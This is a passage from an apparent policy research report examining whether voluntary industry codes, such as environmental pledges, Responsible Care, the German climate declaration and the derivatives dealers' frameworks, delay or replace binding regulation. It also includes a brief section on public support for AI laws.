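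In the first experiment, on plastic waste, some participants read about Coca-Cola's recycling pledges and others did not. Some also learned that the company supported a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles, some learned that it opposed one, and some learned nothing about its position. Coca-Cola has done both in different places, so nobody had to be deceived. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They made the company seem more moral and credible, but no better at persuading people for or against the law.

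In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinion as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, an obscure issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect, and added an environmental group's endorsement of Walmart's efforts to reduce their use. Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read about Walmart than among people who had not, and it rose by about 5 points among the same people from before reading to after. Two of the three laws they asked about were bans, so the severity of the law is unlikely to fully explain the conflict between the earlier papers.

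Two opposing reactions seem to explain the small net effect. People who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with more support for a law. They also thought that someone was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change* describes research with a similar pattern. Reading about companies' climate efforts made conservatives and moderates more supportive of cutting emissions, because private approaches seemed feasible and effective. It also made them less worried about climate change and so less supportive of government action, and the two effects tended to cancel out.

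The papers' findings could be consistent if people take a single company's example mainly as evidence that a rule is workable, but action by a whole industry mainly as evidence that a rule is unnecessary. Conservatives, who often doubt that regulation is practical, would then have more to learn from the company's example than liberals who already favour the law.

But Kim and colleagues also repeated the whole-industry experiment and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant drop. This seriously weakens the claim that codes reduce demand for law among ordinary voters. It is weaker evidence about activists, whom Kim and colleagues did not study. Timing may partly explain the difference in results. Malhotra and colleagues surveyed the public in 2014, and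 by the 2020s many people may have assumed that companies were already making such efforts.

### From a survey answer to a vote

Even a reliable effect in a survey might not last. In *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, Fang and Innocenti (2024) used videos in an experiment with 2,688 Americans. Some explained a carbon tax whose revenue would be shared equally, and others corrected mistaken beliefs about how much other people support climate action. Support for the tax rose at first, but the increase faded after several months. The effect of news about a voluntary code could fade in the same way, although an industry can keep advertising its code while a bill is pending.

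*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested how criticism of companies' voluntary efforts affects support for new laws. Of the 2,112 Swiss voters in the study, one group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about voluntary efforts by retailers to reduce plastic packaging or by car importers to offer cleaner vehicles, and some of these people then read an accusation that the companies were greenwashing, meaning that they were exaggerating or misrepresenting their efforts. The accusation made people think that self-regulation was less effective and that profit and environmental protection were less compatible, but it changed their support for new laws only modestly, and mainly among people on the political right.

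Kolcava concludes that short-term shifts in public opinion are unlikely to keep companies honest, and recommends organised pressure such as petitions and campaigns. Critics can apparently damage a code's reputation without creating much demand for a law. However, both issues were already prominent in Switzerland, so many respondents may have held views that a short text would not change.

None of these experiments includes the time and money that campaigning takes, which are central to the economic models. Survey respondents can support a ban without spending either. A code could therefore forestall a law without changing opinion poll results, by making supporters less willing to campaign.

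This makes the activists' results more important than the voters'. If a code makes campaign organisers lose interest, a stable majority in favour of a law may have little influence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts divert activists from campaigning for regulation, or help companies that lobby regulators directly. Legislators also face party leaders, donors and competing bills, which no survey can reproduce. Finding out whether a code changed legislators' votes requires studying the history of particular laws.

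### Support for AI laws

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether news of AI companies' safety commitments changes support for AI laws. In the closest study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising the adoption of AI-enabled technology. Good news about AI can therefore change opinion about regulating it, but news that AI companies have promised to restrain themselves may have a different effect.

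Polls show that Americans prefer compulsory rules when asked to choose. In June 2026, the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, found that they preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. Preferences elsewhere vary more. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries that asked people to choose between packages of rules. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

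Public support for binding rules may be fairly resistant to argument. In a University of Maryland survey, a majority found convincing the argument that forcing companies to disclose how they train AI systems would be government overreach and violate the companies' privacy. Even so, 74 per cent of respondents favoured requiring companies to disclose this information to the government on request. But the survey did not include the argument that companies were already disclosing it voluntarily, which is the argument a code would support.

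AI companies also start with little credibility. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, only 9.1 per cent thought that the companies' own proposals for AI rules were primarily designed to protect the public. This distrust might make a safety commitment reduce demand for a law less than the tuna or plastics pledges did. Malhotra and colleagues asked people to suppose that the companies really had acted, whereas the public would first have to believe that AI companies had done so.

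## What did voluntary environmental agreements achieve, and did laws follow?

Four environmental schemes are old enough to show what companies promised, what they did and which laws followed. Two are American: the government's 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. The others are German industry's 1995 declaration on climate protection and European carmakers' 1998 promise to cut carbon dioxide emissions.

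Emissions, or at least emissions per unit of output, fell during all four schemes, but they might have fallen anyway. Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies that join a scheme differ from those that stay out. The comparison overstates the scheme's effect if the firms that join were already cutting emissions, and it can understate the effect if the dirtiest firms join.

### The 33/50 programme

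American factories must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxic Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 of these chemicals voluntarily. The 33/50 programme was named after its goals, which were to cut releases from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, report that 1,294 of the 10,167 companies invited agreed to join. Each filed a plan, and more than 82 per cent set a specific target, but the EPA could not enforce the plans or the targets.

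By the EPA's count, the programme met its goal of a 50 per cent cut in releases in 1994, a year early. Participants' releases fell by 59 per cent between 1990 and 1996, compared with 43 per cent for non-participants. But the 50 per cent goal was measured from 1988, so cuts that companies had made before the programme began counted towards it, and an international treaty was already phasing out two of the chemicals.

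To estimate what the programme itself achieved, Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995. They first estimated how likely each firm was to join, given its size, emissions, inspection record and other characteristics. A firm that joined despite a low estimated likelihood may have had a reason the data did not show, such as a clean-up it had already planned. They then corrected for such reasons when estimating what determined emissions, so that they would not attribute the effects of those reasons to the programme.

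With this correction, joining reduced participants' releases by more than 45 per cent of their 1990 level. Between 70 and 85 per cent of the effect came in 1992, the first full year. Khanna and Damon had earlier estimated the reduction at less than 19 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. Firms may have made such a large cut within a year because easy reductions were available, or because they had planned the cuts before joining and the correction did not fully account for this.

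Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, found no effect among 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies, all of which had joined the programme. Plants that had made their own commitment to the EPA cut their releases no more than similar plants that had not. This comparison avoids the differences between companies that join and companies that do not, but it misses any reduction that a company made at all its plants, such as one ordered by head office. Vidovic and Khanna note that another study, which included plants of companies outside the programme, did find a reduction.

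Participants may have faced less regulatory scrutiny in return. Firms that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 participation had reduced inspections of a firm's plants under the Clean Air Act by 26 or 37 per cent, depending on the model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44 per cent. The EPA had said that participation would be "enforcement neutral", but Innes and Sam conclude that regulators were implicitly rewarding participants. Their estimates account for each plant's releases and past violations, but participating plants may also have become better at complying in ways the data do not capture.

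It is hard to find a new law that 33/50 could have forestalled. EPA officials Lyon interviewed did not mention any serious regulatory threat behind the programme. It apparently grew out of requests from large polluters such as Dow, DuPont and Monsanto, which had begun cutting emissions after bad publicity from the inventory and wanted official recognition. However, Innes and Sam find that firms were more likely to join if they operated in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and they take this as a sign that firms wanted to head off tighter rules.

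The main binding law came before the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme. In November 1990, a few months before the EPA sent its first invitations to join, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require emission standards for 189 hazardous air pollutants, including the 33/50 chemicals. Companies therefore had a reason to cut these emissions whether they joined or not. If the programme weakened regulation, it probably did so by leading to lighter enforcement of existing law.

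### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's association adopted Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the programme had more than 100 management practices but did not require members to meet any level of emissions. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could have satisfied by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

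King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 to assess Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level predicted from its size and branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty. When the programme began, members were dirtier than comparable non-members, perhaps because they had more to gain from the protection of a respectable label.

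Members also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but there was no sign that members led the decline.

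In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the circumstances of a company's other plants to isolate cases where a plant's membership in Responsible Care was unrelated to its own pollution. A company joins the programme as a whole, so pressure on one plant can bring in all the others. For example, if pressure from local regulators in New Jersey leads Dow to join, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, whatever its own pollution. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread between a company's plants, which may not be entirely true.

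The final estimates in "Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?", a study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, cover 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase cancelled roughly four years of decline. This is surprising, since the programme's code asked for reductions. One possible explanation is that membership reassured neighbours and campaigners, who then put less pressure on the plant.

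The same researchers found a much better result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. This estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect accidents. If that pressure also makes managers more careful about safety, the estimate is too high. When the researchers instead matched members with non-members that had similar observable characteristics, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller reduction would avoid $180 million in losses a year.

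Chemical companies have stronger reasons of their own to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions, since an explosion can destroy a plant and hurt competitors. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had created its self-regulatory body. The programme therefore seems to have protected the industry's reputation, and may have made plants safer, without reducing pollution.

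In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* examines 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, finds no significant effect on accidents.

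Responsible Care did not prevent Congress from legislating. In 1990, a year after the program began, Congress amended the Clean Air Act with provisions on toxic emissions and the prevention of chemical accidents. But it left the main statute on the safety of chemicals themselves, the Toxic Substances Control Act, largely unchanged until 2016. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Givel, who used previously confidential industry documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. This is evidence of what the industry wanted, but the 27-year wait for reform could have had many other causes.

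### German industry's climate declaration

The German government made a much more specific threat. In December 1994, with a United Nations climate conference in Berlin approaching, it told industry that it might introduce a tax on carbon and energy and an ordinance on the use of waste heat. In March 1995, 15 industry associations published a declaration on climate protection, and the government held back both measures. The European Environment Agency's *Germany*, a case study of the declaration, reports that environmental groups and regional governments had no part in the negotiations because the participants thought including them would slow the talks.

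The associations promised to reduce "specific" carbon dioxide emissions by "up to" 20 per cent between 1987 and 2005. Specific emissions are emissions per unit of output, so a growing industry could meet the target while emitting more in total. "Up to" meant that a much smaller reduction would also count as success. The declaration included no targets for individual companies, no monitoring and no sanctions.

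After heavy criticism, the associations revised the declaration in 1996. They dropped the words "up to" from their pledge, moved the starting year to 1990 and agreed to annual reports verified by the economic research institute RWI. Twelve associations also set targets for total emissions. But the associations still chose their own targets, and people the agency interviewed said these were often deliberately easy to meet. Some of the reductions came from the closure or modernisation of East German factories after reunification. Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, found that by 1994 or 1995 industry had already achieved most of what it promised for 2005.

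The declaration covered about 80 per cent of industrial energy use, which left few non-members for comparison. Böhringer and Frondel (2002), in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, instead compared one industry with its own past. Cement makers had promised to reduce their fuel use to 2,800 kilojoules per kilogram of cement by 2005, 20 per cent below the 1987 level. Between 1974 and 1995 they had already been reducing it by about 20 kilojoules a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 2,780 by 2005, so the promise almost exactly matched the existing trend.

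This is a rough test because an old trend need not continue, the calculation ignores fuel prices, and only the cement industry had enough data from before the declaration. But the result agrees with the wider evidence. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, cites an evaluation that found the declaration's first reported achievements to be about equal to business as usual.

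By 2000 industry had met most of its individual commitments, and it raised the overall target to 28 per cent by 2005 under stronger government influence. The government could therefore have asked for more in 1995. Böhringer and Frondel argue that industry has an information advantage, because outsiders cannot easily tell real effort from what companies would have done anyway.

The tax came in April 1999, four years after the declaration, when a new government of Social Democrats and Greens raised fuel taxes and introduced a tax on electricity. Industry now had both an agreement and a tax, as some associations had feared, although manufacturers at first paid only a fifth of the standard rates on most of their energy. In 2005 the European Union began requiring power stations and heavy industry to hold tradable permits for their carbon dioxide emissions. The waste heat ordinance never came into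 force, but in 2023, 28 years after the declaration, a German law obliged larger energy users to avoid or reuse waste heat where they reasonably could.

The declaration did not cause all of these delays. By 1995 Germany had already been discussing a carbon and energy tax for years without adopting one. Böhringer and Rutherford write that voluntary agreements led several wealthy countries to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes, but stalled tax plans can also lead to voluntary agreements.

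Lyon's suggestion that governments turn to voluntary schemes when they cannot pass a tax draws on an American case. President Clinton proposed a broad energy tax in 1993, and industry groups organised a coalition of 1,400 lobbies against it. The lobbying succeeded, and the White House withdrew the tax when it faced defeat in the Senate. Later that year, the White House announced a climate plan that relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes instead.

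### The carmakers' agreement

In the mid-1990s the European Union wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, down from 186 in 1995. In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised an average of 140 grams by 2008. Japanese and Korean carmakers soon made the same promise for 2009. The European Commission accepted the offers but said it would propose a law if the industry failed.

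Unlike the first German declaration, this agreement had a fixed target and official monitoring, which made failure easy to see. The average fell only to 163 grams by 2004, and in 2007 the Commission concluded that voluntary action would not be enough. In 2008 the average was about 154 grams, so the industry achieved roughly 70 per cent of the promised reduction. Part of that reduction came from buyers switching to diesel cars, which they might have done without the agreement.

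The EU adopted binding limits on CO2 emissions from new cars in April 2009, 11 years after ACEA's promise. The regulation set an average of 130 grams per kilometre, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer had its own target and faced a fine of up to 95 euros per car for every gram above it. The 1998 promise had applied to the industry as a group, so no single company was responsible for breaking it.

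In official tests, average emissions fell by about 2 grams a year between 2000 and 2007, and by about 5 grams a year between 2007 and 2013. The law does not account for all of the faster decline, because fuel prices, the recession and national car taxes also encouraged people to buy smaller cars, and laboratory tests increasingly understated what cars emitted on the road. Even so, the difference suggests that carmakers could have cut emissions faster before 2007.

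It is less clear that the agreement delayed the law by 11 years, because countries with large car industries might well have blocked a strict limit in 1998. But the agreement gave carmakers a decade before the Commission could say they had broken it, and early reports of progress made it harder to argue for acting sooner.

### Why some schemes did better

| Scheme | Target | Outside checking | Threat of law | Measured effect |
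|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Set by the EPA | Public database | No new law in prospect, but air standards on the way | Disputed, possibly large |
| Responsible Care | None for emissions | None until 2005 | General | No cut in pollution, fewer accidents |
| German declaration | Set by industry | None until 1996 | Specific, then suspended | Little beyond the existing trend |
| Carmakers' agreement | Negotiated | Official monitoring | Explicit if the target was missed | Real progress, but target missed |

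A measurable target helps only if it requires more than companies already expect to do, and most of the German targets did not. The IPCC cites a review of 61 environmental programmes, mostly American, in which two thirds did not require participants to set environmental targets and show that they had met them. Almost half had no monitoring requirements.

The effect of outside checking depends on what the checkers examine. Public data on pollutant releases and car emissions let anyone see whether an industry was meeting its target. Certification did much less for Responsible Care, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a pollution plan without checking whether the plan is ambitious.

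None of the four schemes used penalties, so they cannot show how much sanctions would have helped. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which could report a failing plant to a government regulator with the power to shut it down. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes rely on clear, impartial evaluation and on either pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation.

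A threat of regulation also has to last. The German government suspended its threat in return for a promise that required little of industry. It said it would regulate if companies did no more than business as usual, but it had no data from before the declaration, so it could hardly tell whether they had done more. A comparison of voluntary programmes in the magazine Resources (2007) found that rewards and penalties generally made only a limited difference to energy and climate programmes. But the two programmes with the weakest incentives, one of them the German declaration, also had the weakest effects.

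### Speed, cost and delay

Speed is a good argument for voluntary agreements, because a modest cut that starts immediately can prevent more pollution than a stricter rule that takes effect a decade later. In 1990, Congress required the EPA to write a set of air standards and gave it ten years to finish them. If Innes and Sam are right, 33/50 achieved most of its reductions by the end of 1992, before most of those standards existed.

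Voluntary approaches could plausibly cost less, but there is little evidence that they do. Böhringer and Frondel knew of no empirical study of the question, and the European Environment Agency could not obtain cost figures for the German declaration. Enforcement may also be no cheaper. In McEvoy and Stranlund's model, a voluntary agreement costs less to enforce than a tax only if its enforcer can monitor firms better than the government can, or punish them more severely.

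Voluntary schemes can also provide a basis for later laws. By 2009 the EU had years of data on new cars' average emissions in grams per kilometre, and it used the same measure in its binding limits. In 2012 Germany made a tax rebate for manufacturers depend partly on whether industry as a whole met energy-efficiency targets. This turned a promise much like the one in the 1995 declaration into a legal condition for the rebate.

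## What part did self-policing play in leaving derivatives unregulated before 2008?

Bankers and derivatives dealers published a voluntary code for their business in 1993. Between January 1994 and mid-1996, members of Congress introduced ten bills on derivatives and passed none. Congress passed a law in 2000 that kept most of the market free of regulation, and did not impose binding rules until 2010, after the financial crisis. The industry's codes may have helped delay those rules. But lobbying, quarrels between agencies, doubts about the legal validity of existing contracts and a strong belief in free markets could have had the same result.

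A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or the price of oil. Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at an interest rate that follows the market, and worries that rates will rise. It could agree to pay a bank a fixed 5 per cent a year on $10 million and receive the market rate in return. If the market rate is 7 per cent that year, the bank owes the company the difference, $200,000, and if it is 3 per cent, the company owes the bank the same amount. This contract, called an interest rate swap, is "over the counter" because the two parties negotiate it privately instead of trading a standard contract on an exchange.

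The $10 million, known as the notional amount, never changes hands. But the company runs the risk that the bank will fail while it owes the company money. The bank usually offsets its risk by making an opposite swap with another dealer, which may do the same with a third. One failure could therefore spread through the market.

The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, estimated the notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives at $47.5 trillion in March 1995, according to *Financial Derivatives* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's audit agency was then called. Replacing all those contracts at market prices would have cost about $2.2 trillion, a better measure of their economic importance. By June 2008, the bank's estimates were more than $670 trillion for the notional amount and about $20 trillion for the replacement cost.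 The comparison is approximate because the two surveys covered different sets of countries.

"Unregulated" is slightly misleading, because federal regulators examined the banks that dealt in derivatives and set their capital requirements. Banks held about two thirds of the derivatives on the books of the 15 largest American dealers in 1995. The gap in regulation was in the contracts themselves and in the dealers that belonged to securities firms and insurance companies.

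### The first code and the first bills

Gerald Corrigan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, started the debate in early 1992 with a speech warning about derivatives. Several federal agencies then announced studies. The Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers, officials and academics, published its own in July 1993. American Banker's *Rise in derivatives poses no fundamental risks to market, study says* quotes a Wall Street official who said the Group's purpose was to ensure that "the voices of doom and gloom were not the only voices". One of the study's authors denied that it was a response to the government's work.

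The study made 24 recommendations, only four of them for regulators. It advised dealers to value their holdings at market prices every day and use computer models to test how risky they were, and it said senior managers should understand why their firm used derivatives. The study took no position on minimum capital, which regulators were then considering, and concluded that existing regulation could deal with the risks. Many firms took up the advice. By December 1994, 54 per cent of institutions were testing how risky their derivatives were and another 39 per cent planned to start within a year, according to American Banker's *Landmark Derivatives Guide By Group of 30 Credited for Keeping Industry*.

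In May 1994, GAO's *Financial Derivatives* called on Congress to require federal safety and soundness regulation of every major American over-the-counter dealer. GAO warned that the failure of one of the 15 large dealers could endanger the others, that the government would probably have to intervene in a severe crisis, and that nobody could make dealers follow the guidelines.

Members of Congress introduced six derivatives bills that year. One, by Henry Gonzalez and Jim Leach of the House banking committee, would have required regulators to set consistent standards for accounting, disclosure, capital and examinations. Edward Markey, who chaired a House subcommittee on finance, held hearings on whether a law was needed. American Banker's *Markey indicates that legislation may be needed for derivatives market* quotes him as "not at all convinced" that "volunteerism by the dealers" and small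 changes by regulators would be enough. All three industry witnesses at his first hearing opposed a law, including Corrigan, who had moved to an affiliate of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of J.P. Morgan, who had led the Group of Thirty study.

Markey wanted rules on selling derivatives to local governments, and asked whether Congress should act or wait for "the horror stories to come in from cities and towns". Richard Breeden, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), replied that taxpayers could vote out a treasurer who invested badly. That December, Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy after its treasurer lost about $1.7 billion on risky investments made partly with borrowed money.

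Meanwhile, the SEC was negotiating with the securities firms. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, told Markey's subcommittee that he would ask for legislation only if the talks failed, according to American Banker's *Looks like Congress won't go gunning for derivatives this summer*. This closely resembles the bargaining Segerson and Miceli modelled, in which a regulator accepts a voluntary agreement instead of pressing for an uncertain law.

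The firms had made their offer in April, a month before GAO called for a law. In a letter to the SEC, the Securities Industry Association (1994) wrote on behalf of eight firms that a voluntary structure would be "more efficient and productive than developing other supervisory structures". The firms proposed to report their hedges, large credit risks, internal controls and funding. Although they wanted to avoid a law that supervised them, they also asked the SEC to help design legislation that would make derivatives contracts legally secure.

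### The Derivatives Policy Group

In March 1995, two weeks after trading losses of more than $1 billion destroyed the British bank Barings, six securities firms announced a voluntary oversight framework. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers, Salomon Brothers and CS First Boston called themselves the Derivatives Policy Group, with Corrigan as chairman. The Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995) reported that the firms hoped "to head off a congressional crackdown". Levitt, whose agency had helped write the framework, said he had resisted seeking a law partly because he "would not know precisely what to ask for".

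The framework's written terms were fairly demanding. The firms agreed to follow guidance on internal controls and to explain the main risks to less expert customers. Five of them sent quarterly reports to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The sixth, CS First Boston, ran its derivatives business through an affiliate that the Bank of England regulated. The reports covered revenue, the volume of contracts and each firm's 20 largest credit exposures. The firms identified their trading partners only by code, but the agencies could ask for the names.

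Each firm also estimated its "capital at risk", the loss it expected to exceed in only one week out of 100. A firm with an estimate of $50 million expected to lose more than that in about one week every two years, but the estimate did not measure how much more it might lose. The firms therefore agreed to estimate their losses under extreme conditions too. They rejected the multiplier that bank regulators used to convert capital-at-risk estimates into required capital.

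GAO found in 1996 that the firms had sent every report they had promised. But outside auditors who reviewed the firms' models gave no opinion on them, because no accepted standard existed for judging a model. The framework had no penalties, and neither agency could routinely examine the derivatives affiliates or impose capital requirements on them. Officials told GAO they relied on their oversight of the parent firms and on the firms' concern for their reputations.

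The framework also left out three insurance companies whose affiliates dealt in derivatives, including American International Group (AIG). Insurers accounted for only 4 per cent of the large dealers' derivatives in 1995, but their volume had grown faster than that of banks or securities firms in four of the previous five years.

The code did not stop politicians from proposing laws. Five days after the launch, Senator Byron Dorgan announced in *Antiderivative Legislation* (1995) that he would introduce a bill. By June 1996 there were four new bills in Congress, including proposals to make every dealer register with the SEC, to create a federal derivatives commission and to let the Federal Reserve set up a self-regulatory organisation for dealers, roughly like today's FINRA for brokers. None of the bills got out of committee.

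GAO eventually stopped pursuing its 1994 recommendation. On its list of past recommendations, GAO explains that, since the market had suffered no major catastrophe, the Derivatives Policy Group's voluntary action had "replaced the urgency for congressional action". This is unusually direct evidence that a code weakened the case for a law, because it comes from the body that had asked for the law. However, GAO did not vote on legislation, and it cited the lack of a catastrophe as well as the code.

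### The fight over the CFTC's questions

American law made most futures contracts illegal unless they traded on an exchange. A swap can resemble a futures contract, so the losing party might persuade a court that its swap was an illegal future and refuse to pay. In 1992 Congress gave the CFTC the power to grant exemptions, and in January 1993 the agency exempted most swaps between large institutions. The Group of Thirty published its code six months later, so the code cannot explain the exemption.

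In May 1998 the CFTC, under its chairwoman Brooksley Born, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, which asked whether its rules still suited the market and invited comments on possible changes, including on registration, capital and reporting. The CFTC wrote that the document "in no way alters the current status" of any contract. But the same day, Levitt, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan issued a joint statement opposing it. They questioned the CFTC's authority over the market, warned that its action might increase legal uncertainty and said they were prepared to pursue legislation.

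In July, Born (1998) argued in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* against a House bill that would have stopped the CFTC from acting even in a market emergency. Six days later she made the same objection to a draft law from the Treasury.

Born's opponents defended self-policing, by which they usually meant each firm's checks on its counterparties (the other parties to its contracts) rather than the industry's written codes. They argued that a firm would check carefully because it would lose money if a counterparty failed. Greenspan told Congress that July that "regulation of derivatives transactions that are privately negotiated by professionals is unnecessary", apart from the existing supervision of dealers for safety and soundness. Lawrence Summers, Rubin's deputy, described the parties as "eminently capable of protecting themselves from fraud and counterparty insolvencies".

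Greenspan thought that the firms' self-interest would protect the market, an argument that does not depend on a code. The Derivatives Policy Group, by contrast, had promised to give information to government agencies. A dealer has good reason to ask whether its counterparty can pay, but much less reason to ask what that counterparty's failure would do to everyone else. Reporting to an agency might partly overcome this limit of self-interest.

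Two months later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It had started the year with less than $5 billion of capital and held derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion. The New York Federal Reserve brought the fund's creditors together, and 14 banks and securities firms, including all six members of the Derivatives Policy Group, put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly failure. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, concluded in April 1999 that firms had given the fund generous credit without really understanding its risks.

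This was evidence against the counterparty argument, but it did not change the direction of policy. In October 1998, within weeks of the rescue, Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on over-the-counter derivatives until the end of March 1999. The April report recommended that Congress let the SEC and the CFTC require more information about the derivatives affiliates of the firms they regulated, although the Federal Reserve did not join that recommendation. The change would have made the kind of reporting that the six firms had volunteered a legal duty, but Congress did not adopt it.

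Born left office in June 1999. In November the Working Group, now including her successor, unanimously recommended that Congress exclude most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the futures law. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed in December 2000, did this and also exempted many energy derivatives, restricted the SEC's power over swaps, and preempted state gambling laws that might have voided some contracts. Dealers no longer needed a voluntary code to avoid CFTC regulation, because the statute now protected them from it.

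### The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks

Another gap was that the SEC regulated investment banks' brokerage subsidiaries but had no general authority over the whole group. GAO notes that a 1999 act allowed an investment bank's holding company to ask for SEC supervision but did not require it to do so.

In 2004 the SEC set up a separate voluntary programme under its own rules. Firms had a reason to join because a new EU law required supervision of entire financial groups, and an American group without an equivalent supervisor at home could be placed under a European one. Five investment banks joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC could examine their parent companies and unregulated affiliates. In return, the firms could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerage subsidiaries needed.

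The earlier code had helped prepare for this arrangement. In 1996 the SEC was already considering whether to allow such models, and GAO reported that the agencies planned to use the Derivatives Policy Group's estimates to judge how well the models worked.

None of the five firms survived 2008 as an independent investment bank outside bank regulation. Bear Stearns almost failed in March, and JPMorgan Chase bought it. In September, Lehman went bankrupt, Merrill agreed to a sale to Bank of America, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's inspector general found that SEC staff had noticed Bear Stearns' high borrowing and growing concentration in mortgage securities but had not made the firm reduce them.

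On 26 September 2008 Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, closed the programme, saying the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He blamed the fact that firms could leave whenever they liked. But the inspector general's findings suggest that the SEC also failed to use the influence it had. Compulsory supervision might not have helped much if the supervisors had behaved the same way.

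### Crisis and binding rules

AIG, which the 1995 framework had left out, needed a government rescue in the same month. Its derivatives unit had sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller promises to pay if a loan or security defaults. Many of these swaps covered securities based on American mortgages. As those securities lost value, counterparties demanded collateral that AIG could not provide, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. A federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, supervised AIG because the company owned a savings bank, but the agency did not recognise the danger in time.

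Some bankers admitted that codes had a basic weakness. In August 2008 CRMPG III, an industry group led by Corrigan and another banker, published *Containing Systemic Risk*, which acknowledged that a few firms acting alone can hardly "hold the line on best practices" in a booming market. A dealer that is more cautious than its competitors loses business to them.

In October 2008 Greenspan told a House committee that people who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, himself especially, were "in a state of shocked disbelief". He accepted that credit default swaps had serious problems but still defended most other derivatives, and said the late-1990s debate had been about interest rate and currency contracts. This last point is reasonable as an account of what officials could foresee, but less persuasive as a defence of the 2000 act, which also covered kinds of swap that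 hardly existed yet.

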